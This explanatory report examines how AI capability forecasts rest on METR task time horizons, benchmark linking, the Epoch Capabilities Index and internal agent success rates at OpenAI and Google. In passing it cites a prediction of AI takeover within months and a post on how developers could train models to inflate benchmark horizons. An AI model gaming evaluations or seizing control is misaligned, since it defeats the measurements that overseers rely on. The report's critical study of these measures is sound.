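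Forecasts of distant milestones usually have a long right tail. In December 2025, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after the 10% date, but the 90% date is more than fifty years after the median. No milestone can arrive before today, but data shortages or a missing breakthrough could delay one for decades. The mean of his distribution can't be earlier than 2035 and could be much later. If part of the last 10% is the chance that the milestone never arrives, the distribution has no mean.

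Allowing for the chance that a milestone never arrives also makes the median later. If a forecaster puts that chance at 20%, the overall median is the date by which the milestone has arrived in 62.5% of the futures in which it ever arrives. A median calculated from those futures alone would be earlier. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, but did not specify how much of that was for a later arrival and how much was for "never".

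### Comparing statements from late 2026

METR's findings led many people to publish new dates in November. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed slightly with the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved to earlier dates. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil said he expected a longer wait.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
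|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Zvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |
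| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |

The forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher are easy to compare because they use the same definition and year. Patel describes a similar event but gives neither a probability nor an exact date.

Erdil's 20% is roughly comparable with the 35–65%. His probability for the year before can't be higher than 20%, so he is clearly more sceptical. Lifland and colleagues also expect the milestone to be reached so soon because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Some of the difference may come from their assumption that nobody deliberately slows progress.

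Erdil's median of 2040 is for a different event, full automation, which presumably includes physical work. Comparing it with a 2027 date for AI researchers would make the disagreement look larger than it is. Zvi also reports a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano of a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months. That prediction doesn't belong in either comparison, because AI could reach any of these abilities without taking control.

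### Forecasts with conditions

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies or levels of investment, since officials can't learn the effects of their decisions from a single probability. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of a four-year delay in reaching a one-month task time horizon is conditional in this way, because it assumes that compute follows OpenAI's spending projections.

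Forecasters can also make a probability conditional on a test result. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters gave probabilities assuming various hypothetical results. One question was how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

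Readers can easily mistake conditional forecasts for claims about cause and effect. In an invented example, regulation makes a milestone less likely whether progress is fast or slow, but governments are more likely to regulate when progress is fast.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of regulation | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone by 2030 with regulation | 60% | 5% |
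| Chance of the milestone by 2030 without regulation | 80% | 10% |

The overall chance of the milestone is 52% if governments regulate and 32% if they don't. The chance is higher with regulation because regulation is a sign that AI is already advancing quickly, not because it speeds up AI. In a simulation, the modeller can avoid confusing the two by changing the amount of compute and leaving everything else alone. Anyone asking experts has to tell them what should stay fixed.

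Forecasters can also leave conditions unstated. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't made clear whether its dates accounted for government intervention. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed they didn't. The team now forecasts what will happen if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so some of its older dates may not be directly comparable with the new ones.

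A forecast that changes policy is hard to score. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast helps bring about the pause the team wants, its no-slowdown condition will fail and it can't be scored. If companies slow down only a little, people can argue about whether the slowdown was "substantial". Forecasts of early dates may also attract investment that helps them come true. Predictions that fall due within months avoid much of this, because policy has little time to change. The under-4% figure from August was one of these, and the team could compare it with METR's estimate by November.

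## Do indicators keep the same scale when tests are revised or replaced?

The trends behind AI forecasts run for years, but most tests are useful for only a year or two. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On WinoGrande, an early test of common-sense reasoning, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right. Forecasters therefore have to combine results from several tests to measure a long trend, and combining them badly can change the estimated growth rate.

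A revision that halves every model's task time horizon only makes forecast dates later by one doubling time, like any other error that all the models share. A revision that changes the gaps between models does more damage. If the old and new figures are related by

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = c + s\,\log_2 H_{\text{old}}$$

then *c* shifts the whole trend and *s* stretches it. Each doubling on the old test counts as *s* doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of *d* months becomes *d*/*s*. With *s* = 1.2, a six-month doubling time becomes five months, although no model has changed. Over three years, the forecast goes from 64-fold growth to 147-fold.

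### METR's revisions

METR's original suite, Time Horizon 1, had 170 tasks. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 of those it kept. The new tasks all came from HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the suite, and had passed METR's quality checks since the first version. Most of the tasks METR removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of these had measured human times, down from six, so METR relied on estimates for 84% of them, up from 57%.

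METR also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran three models on the new suite with both programs. The figure for o3 was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, and the figures for the other two models differed by only a minute between programs. The choice of tasks and luck in individual runs therefore explain most of the changes below.

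| Model | Time Horizon 1 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. Six of the seven new estimates are inside the old 95% intervals, but this is weaker evidence that the scale stayed the same than it seems, because the intervals describe what an entirely new set of tasks might give, and 155 of the original 170 tasks are still in the suite.

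The additional long tasks made the measurements more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell by nearly half as a multiple of the estimate, and the lower end rose from 0.38 to 0.53 times the estimate.

The next table shows how the fitted doubling time changed. As an invented example, the last column uses each doubling time to calculate how long a task time horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to one work-month of 167 hours.

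| Suite | Models included | Doubling time in days (95% interval) | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 | since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 24 |
| Time Horizon 1 | since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 21 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 (107–161) | 16 |
| Time Horizon 1 | since 2024 | 109 | 14 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 | 11 |

The revision alone shortens the wait by three to four months. The choice of starting year has a larger effect than the revision, and whether the pace really changed in 2024 is a separate question. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is between METR's two new figures of 4.3 and 2.9 months.

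The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. However, METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. It reused their old figures, which assumes that the revision would not have changed them. This is a strong assumption, because the revision cut the task time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by a third and that of the other by more than half.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better but accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity. The March correction to the curve-fitting changed the trend less. According to Metavert, the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12, and the doubling time since 2023 is now 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

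The Time Horizon 1.1 test suite soon had few tasks left that were too hard for the newest models. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite has 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6, released a week after the suite, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

In November METR changed the content of its tests as well as their length. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include grading philosophical arguments and designing AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score, and that models are weaker at such work than at coding. One curve fitted to both kinds of task could give a model a shorter task time horizon than a curve fitted to coding tasks alone. Kinniment and colleagues, who present the new results, say in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Connecting the November results to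 the older trend requires models that METR has tested on both suites.

### How many shared models does a link need?

Linking means placing scores from two tests on one scale. Costa linked METR's two versions in August 2026 by fitting the equation above to seven models with results on both. The slope *s* was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 turns 165 days into 137 and 109 days into 90, close to the 131 and 89 that METR found with the new version. A stretched scale would therefore produce most of the apparent speed-up between the versions. But the interval is wide enough that an old doubling time of 165 days could become anything from 119 to 162.

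Costa left out each model in turn to check whether any one was responsible for the stretch, and the slope stayed between 1.13 and 1.28. But this check can miss the influence of two similar models, because one stays in when the other is left out. The January figures for the seven models in the table above give a slope of 1.26, which falls to 1.03 without the two versions of GPT-4. So the stretch is mainly between the GPT-4 era and 2025, with little sign of it among the 2025 models.

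This may be because METR's half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than its two-minute tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found. When difficulty hardly rises with task length, a few more passes or failures can change a model's task time horizon a lot. The revision probably has less effect on forecasts that fit a trend only to models from 2025 onwards, although five models are too few to be sure.

Seven shared models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculates that they give an 80% chance of detecting a stretch of about 25% in the scale, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take 31 models. An undetected 10% stretch matters for a long forecast. With a doubling time of 131 days, three years contain 8.4 doublings, and a 10% error in that number changes the result by a factor of 1.8.

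The number needed depends on which models the testers choose. The standard error of the slope is roughly

$$\frac{\text{scatter around the line}}{\text{spread of the old scores} \times \sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of shared models. Doubling the spread has the same effect as testing four times as many models, so about eight models with twice the spread could replace 31. They would have to include weak, old ones, which are the hardest to get. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

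The choice of scale can matter even more than the number of models. Costa also compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 with raw percentages, 1.98 with the logarithm of the percentage, and 0.98 with the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The same twelve scores can therefore show almost no stretch or a near-doubling. The logit suits scores that can't go above 100%, but so does a similar transformation, the probit, which gave 1.04. Costa calls this comparison a stress test because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning.

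These links were part of Costa's wider audit of the public evidence on 62 AI systems. Costa found estimates of training compute for 43 of them and METR task time horizons for 26, but both for only seven. Companies that keep their models closed rarely publish their compute, and none of the 35 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) had a recorded task time horizon. Forecasts that tie task time horizons to compute, like that of Whitfill and colleagues, can therefore use data from very few models.

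Costa selected the 62 systems for this purpose and warns that they aren't a census. For example, the gap for open-weight models exists partly because the record uses only Time Horizon 1.1. METR's published figures for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and other open-weight models come from the older suite.

The record also depends heavily on one organisation, METR, whose Time Horizon 1.1 is the source of 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to having 1.85 equally large sources. A fault in METR's tasks could therefore affect most of the evidence. Reanalyses like ErnestScribbler's can reveal mistakes in METR's calculations, but they use METR's data and don't add independent measurements.

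### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes a long series by linking dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Each AI model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

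A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%. A steeper slope means the benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks to a common scale. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so its ability is 2. On a harder test, A scores 27% and model B scores 73%. If the harder test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty is 3 and B's ability is 4, two units above A's. If its slope is 2, its difficulty is 2.5 and B's ability is 3, only one unit above A's.

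Scores from another shared model can show which slope is correct. A model that scores 73% on the easy test has an ability of 1. It should score 12% on the harder test if the slope is 1, or 5% if the slope is 2. On a short test, chance could easily hide that difference, so linking the tests well requires many shared models with a range of abilities.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had scores on only about seven benchmarks, and they excluded any model with scores on three or fewer.

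The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The frontier advances 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The published index expresses the same abilities in different units, in which GPT-5 scores 150.

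Adding data can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. When a benchmark is new, nearly all models do badly on it, which shows that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Once a stronger model does well on one, its estimated difficulty can fall, and the ability estimates for other models tested on it can change too. Scores also depend on how the benchmarks are divided. Splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. A forecast that uses the index should therefore state the date of the version it started from.

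Ho and colleagues extended the trend three years, to October 2028, and got an ability of about 4.4. The confidence interval for the yearly rate allows a rise of 1.35 to 2.0 units over that time. To give the result a meaning, they converted it into a task time horizon with a formula fitted to models that METR had also tested:

$$\text{task time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's figures. It converts the projection to a task time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be round-the-clock weeks, because the formula converts an ability of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, close to a full working year.

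The conversion to task time horizons magnifies small errors. A difference of 0.1 units, less than the gap between GPT-5 and o3, changes the time horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues give the implied doubling time as around five months in the text but about four in a footnote, and the footnote matches the formula. Over three years, a five-month doubling time gives 147-fold growth, while the formula gives about 440-fold.

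They call the projection naive because it leaves out what drives the trend, such as growth in compute or AI's help with research. A single number also can't fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on a programming benchmark than its index score predicts. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. The benchmarks are also probably weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, and some contain many errors.

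### What survives if only the ranking is reliable?

The ECI rises in a nearly straight line, whereas METR's task time horizon curves sharply upwards on an ordinary axis. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither measures how much better AI has become. To do that, a scale would need units that represent the same improvement at every point, as degrees on a thermometer do. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

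The same improvement can look large or small depending on the scale. Opus 4.5 has a task time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 has one of about 12. If each additional hour represented the same gain in ability, the step between them would be bigger than all previous progress in AI. Measured in doublings, the step is a little over one, compared with more than nine from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5. METR's data can't show which description is right.

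Chess-style ratings have meaningful units because they can be converted into odds of winning, but a model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming. The ECI formula assumes that rising from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same gain in ability as rising from 50% to 73%, and that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the scores just as well. If each benchmark may have its own curve shape, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

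The order of the models seems fairly robust. METR's January revision changed individual task time horizons by up to 57%, yet the seven models in the table kept the same order. The order still depends on the subject, as the results for Claude and Gemini show, and on how clearly the models differ. The two versions of GPT-4 ended up almost tied.

Some forecasts need only a ranking and the models' release dates.

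| Forecast | Is a ranking enough? |
|---|---|
| A new model will take first place within six months | Yes. Past releases show how often this happens. |
| An open-weight model will overtake today's best closed model within a year | Yes. Past releases show how long earlier leaders stayed ahead. |
| The best task time horizon will reach one work-month in 2027 | No. METR could check the result on a fixed suite, but the predicted date depends on the scale. |
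| AI will improve twice as much next year as this year | No. "Twice as much" requires equal units. |

Even the forecasts in the first two rows assume that companies keep releasing models in much the same way. Lewis imagines Anthropic holding one very strong model. Releasing it in a single step would change the top of the ranking once, while releasing a hundred small improvements on the way would change it a hundred times for the same total progress.

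The forecast date for a one-month task time horizon can depend on the scale used to extrapolate. Suppose the best model's task time horizon is 1 hour in year 0, 2 hours in year 1 and 4 hours in year 2. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these values reaches 16 hours in year 4. A straight line fitted to their square roots also fits the three points well, but reaches 16 hours in year 6. Both scales rank the models identically, so a forecaster who trusts only the ranking has no basis for choosing between the dates.

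A forecaster can still choose the scale on which past growth has been steadiest. Since 2019, METR's figures have stayed much closer to a straight line on a logarithmic axis than on an ordinary one, which is a good reason to extrapolate the logarithm. The extrapolation depends on the pattern continuing and on METR's tests measuring the same thing, not on each doubling being an equal step in ability. Lewis's objection is much stronger against claims that AI has become "ten times better", or that a large rise on the chart will bring an equally large gain in what AI can do.

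## Do the indicators predict performance on real work?

Most people who read forecasts of benchmark scores want to know what AI will do in offices and laboratories. A forecaster who uses a score as a leading indicator of such work has to show that the two are related. This requires clearly defining an outcome, such as the share of an engineer's tasks that a model finishes without help, and measuring both the score and the outcome for the same models. The forecaster also has to predict some outcomes before knowing them, because a formula with a few adjustable numbers can fit almost any short history. The relation must also hold for models newer than those used to find it, because developers train their models on tasks like those in popular tests, so a score can rise faster than the ability it once reflected.

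The equation for linking two tests also works here. If *H* is a model's task time horizon on a benchmark and *W* is its horizon on real work, then

$$\log_2 W = c + s\,\log_2 H$$

Suppose *s* is 1 and real-work horizons are always an eighth of benchmark horizons. Real work then reaches any given horizon three doubling times after the benchmark does, or 13 months later with METR's doubling time of 4.3 months. A forecaster can correct this error of level after measuring the gap once. An error of slope is worse because the delay keeps growing and estimating *s* takes repeated measurements. If *s* is 0.5, for example, real-work horizons double only once for every two doublings on the benchmark.

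### Links between indicators

Developers plan training compute years ahead, so a reliable link between compute and test scores would be very useful for forecasting. The evidence for such a link is limited. Whitfill and colleagues based theirs on two model families, and Costa found only seven systems with figures for both compute and task time horizon. The link also fit newer models poorly, because their time horizons grew faster while compute growth did not speed up. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it leaves out what models learn later through reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

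More data support the link between the Epoch Capabilities Index and task time horizons. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam doesn't say how many models support the rule, but METR had results for only about 26 models on its January suite.

The rule fits the recent pace of progress well. Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, and METR's own data since 2023 give 4.3 months. However, any two quantities that rise every year will look closely related.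 A stronger test would be whether models ahead of the trend on the index are also ahead of the trend on METR's tasks.

Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30–40 hours. That is as long as, or longer than, the longest tasks in METR's January suite.

Time horizons can be very different outside software. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimated them from nine existing benchmarks, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and found similar exponential trends in other fields. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but METR's estimates for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every 4.3 months, that gap amounts to a delay of about two years. Many of the estimates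 extend beyond the lengths of the tasks in the benchmarks, so they are only weak evidence that horizons grow at similar rates across fields.

Even within software, longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track how long a job takes. Kwa, writing for METR, could not explain the result.

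### Developers and maintainers

In a 2025 trial, METR tested how AI affects the real work of experienced open-source developers. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The AI tools of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models, had a 50% task time horizon of about an hour.

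These two results are compatible. METR's benchmark measures whether a model can finish an isolated task by itself. The trial measured how long people took, including the time they spent writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. The developers also had experience that METR's human testers lacked. But anyone who assumed that a model with an hour-long time horizon would make these developers faster would have been wrong, because they became slower.

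By February 2026, METR had data suggesting that newer models materially sped up developers. Benchmark scores and the measured speed-up had both risen, but two trials are too few to show how they are related. METR also concluded that its method had become unreliable. Some developers expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it, so they refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. The true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one as a result.

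Working with several agents at once causes another problem. Suppose a developer needs two hours to do a task alone, or three hours with an agent while two other agents work on other tasks. Each task takes 50% longer with agents, but the developer finishes three tasks in three hours instead of six hours.

Automated marking can also overstate success. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real changes to open-source software, counts a model's patch as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would reject half of the passing patches for poor code quality or broken conventions.

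A gap of this kind does more than shift the forecast by a few doublings. If maintainers rejected half of the passing patches at every task length, no model could have more than half of its patches accepted, so an 80% horizon for acceptable patches would not exist. In practice, rejection rates probably differ between short and long tasks, and contributors can often revise a patch after a first rejection. A forecaster would need to know whether the rejection rate is falling, which a single figure can't show.

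### Work that needs judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes work that a program can't mark. METR's researchers found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models show signs of progress on evaluation design. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the level at which a model would actually be useful. These verbal grades rank models but don't measure how far apart they are, so they can't be used to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

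Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may be poorly defined or take months to appear. If models improve faster at work that programs can check, a benchmark made of such work will overstate how fast they improve at other work.

METR has also tested agents on a research problem with a precise score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people need roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% gain. METR started six models from the March 2026 state of the project, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1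 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%.

GPT-5's 50% task time horizon is about 3.6 hours, so its failure to make improvements that take people 16 hours is unsurprising. In this case, the benchmark was a roughly accurate guide to the model's ability. The 16-hour estimate is very uncertain, though. It comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate, and most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work.

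### Witkin's objections to METR's tasks

Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He starts with differences that METR itself lists between its original tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. METR also rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

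That is a strong objection to reading the chart's hours as hours of office work, but a weaker one to the growth rate, because Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar pace on the messier tasks.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training. He could identify 35 of the original suite's 46 HCAST task families. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Seeing answers would make newer models look better than they are and could steepen the trend. Barry later checked the January suite and found that leaving out public tasks usually changes a model's task time horizon by only 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception.

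Witkin is also concerned that the human testers were paid $50–100 an hour, so they could earn more by working slowly. But METR also paid bonuses. Testers who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and the fastest received an additional bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At $75 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, someone who finished first in three hours would earn $675, while someone who succeeded in five hours but wasn't the fastest would earn $525. The bonuses therefore made the incentive to work slowly much weaker, at least for people who thought they could be fastest.

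METR's January note responds to this type of criticism by distinguishing the level of the trend from its slope. The longest of METR's tasks is about 10,000 times the length of the shortest, so even errors that grow with task length have little effect on the doubling time. If the recorded times were correct for the shortest tasks but three times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months would really be 4.9 months. The error would be larger for a trend that covers only the longest tasks.

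Deliberately training models on similar tasks could distort the slope more. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original suite, says the suite had only six tasks in the two- to four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its models on such contests could raise their task time horizons without improving them much at other work. METR's note acknowledges more generally that developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task a program can grade, so a benchmark that didn't overstate real performance would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

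### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published success rates for tasks that their own researchers had given to AI agents. These rates are much closer to the outcome forecasters care about, because nobody designed the tasks as a test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose, but people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

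A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts tasks that agents completed by themselves. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
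| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Success rates differ so much between types of task that a change in what researchers delegate can look like progress. Suppose agents receive only monitoring tasks and coding for serving models, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring rises from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though no model has improved. OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks may explain part of the increase. Such changes could also hide progress if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents more.

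Judging success is difficult too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Maintainers found the same problem with patches that passed their tests.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process. According to Naam, Google also published success rates by task length, but only for one period, so they can show a gap in level but not a trend.

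### The 33-fold gap

Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting the capability index into METR's 80% task time horizon gives estimates of about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times higher) and six hours for Google (41 times higher). For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the gap is more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI's two published success rates allow a rough check. If the tasks in each band are centred on 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's logistic curve gives these results:

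| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's, but the match is partly luck. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and this calculation makes no such allowance. The calculation also extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. If the October success rate on the shorter tasks had been 44% or 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 9 or 26 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have stayed between about 1.8 and 2.6 hours.

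At 50% success, performance on real work at OpenAI improved at almost the same pace as on METR's benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark misjudges the level of performance rather than its rate of improvement. At 80%, performance on real work seems to have improved far more slowly. Two success rates aren't enough to establish this, but Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data for June to October.

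Some of the gap in level comes from how each source measures human time. METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink the gaps to factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or seven to nine months of progress. OpenAI says only that its estimates are the time "a human" would take, so the right correction could be much smaller.

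How researchers use agents affects the comparison in both directions. Benchmark tasks come with full instructions, while a busy researcher may give an agent a vague request. If a researcher steps in to save time, a task the agent might have completed alone counts as a failure. On the other hand, researchers probably avoid giving agents work they expect to go wrong, which raises the success rate.

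The forecasters Naam criticises had anticipated part of the objection. METR had already warned that a 50% time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team expected a gap between benchmarks and real work. The *AI 2027* chart predicted performance on METR-style tasks, so shorter horizons inside OpenAI don't by themselves show that the prediction was wrong, though they do show how much extra time a forecast for real work may have to allow.

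How much depends on the slope. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the wait for 80% success on longer real-world tasks would be:

| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | 4.9 | 21 months | almost 8 years |
| One work-month (167 hours) | 9.3 | 40 months | almost 15 years |

If AI improves as fast on real work as on the benchmark, the 33-fold gap alone delays a forecast by about 22 months. A forecaster could add that delay and continue to use METR's trend. But if reliability on real work is improving at the slow rate assumed in the last column, the benchmark trend is of little use for predicting when companies can leave long tasks to AI.

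## How can a change of pace be told from noise?

If AI progress has recently sped up, trends fitted to older models will predict dates that are too late for every later milestone. Several groups reported a speed-up in 2026, but evidence for a recent change always comes from the small number of newest models.

### Eight invented scores

Suppose a company releases one model a quarter, and the models score 100, 103, 107, 109, 113, 119, 123 and 126 on a capability index. The table shows three shapes fitted to these scores by least squares. The "typical miss" is the root-mean-square distance between the scores and the fit.

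| Shape | Points gained per quarter | Typical miss | Forecast a year after the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.8 | 0.9 | 141 |
| Line that bends at the fourth model | 3.1, then 4.3 | 0.6 | 144 |
| Line with a jump before the sixth model | 3.3, plus one jump of 3.3 | 0.4 | 139 |

The scores come from a steady rise of 4 points a quarter plus random errors of about 1 point. Yet an analyst who fitted the bend could report that progress had sped up by almost 40%, and one who fitted the jump could report a breakthrough, even though the jump gives the lowest forecast of the three.

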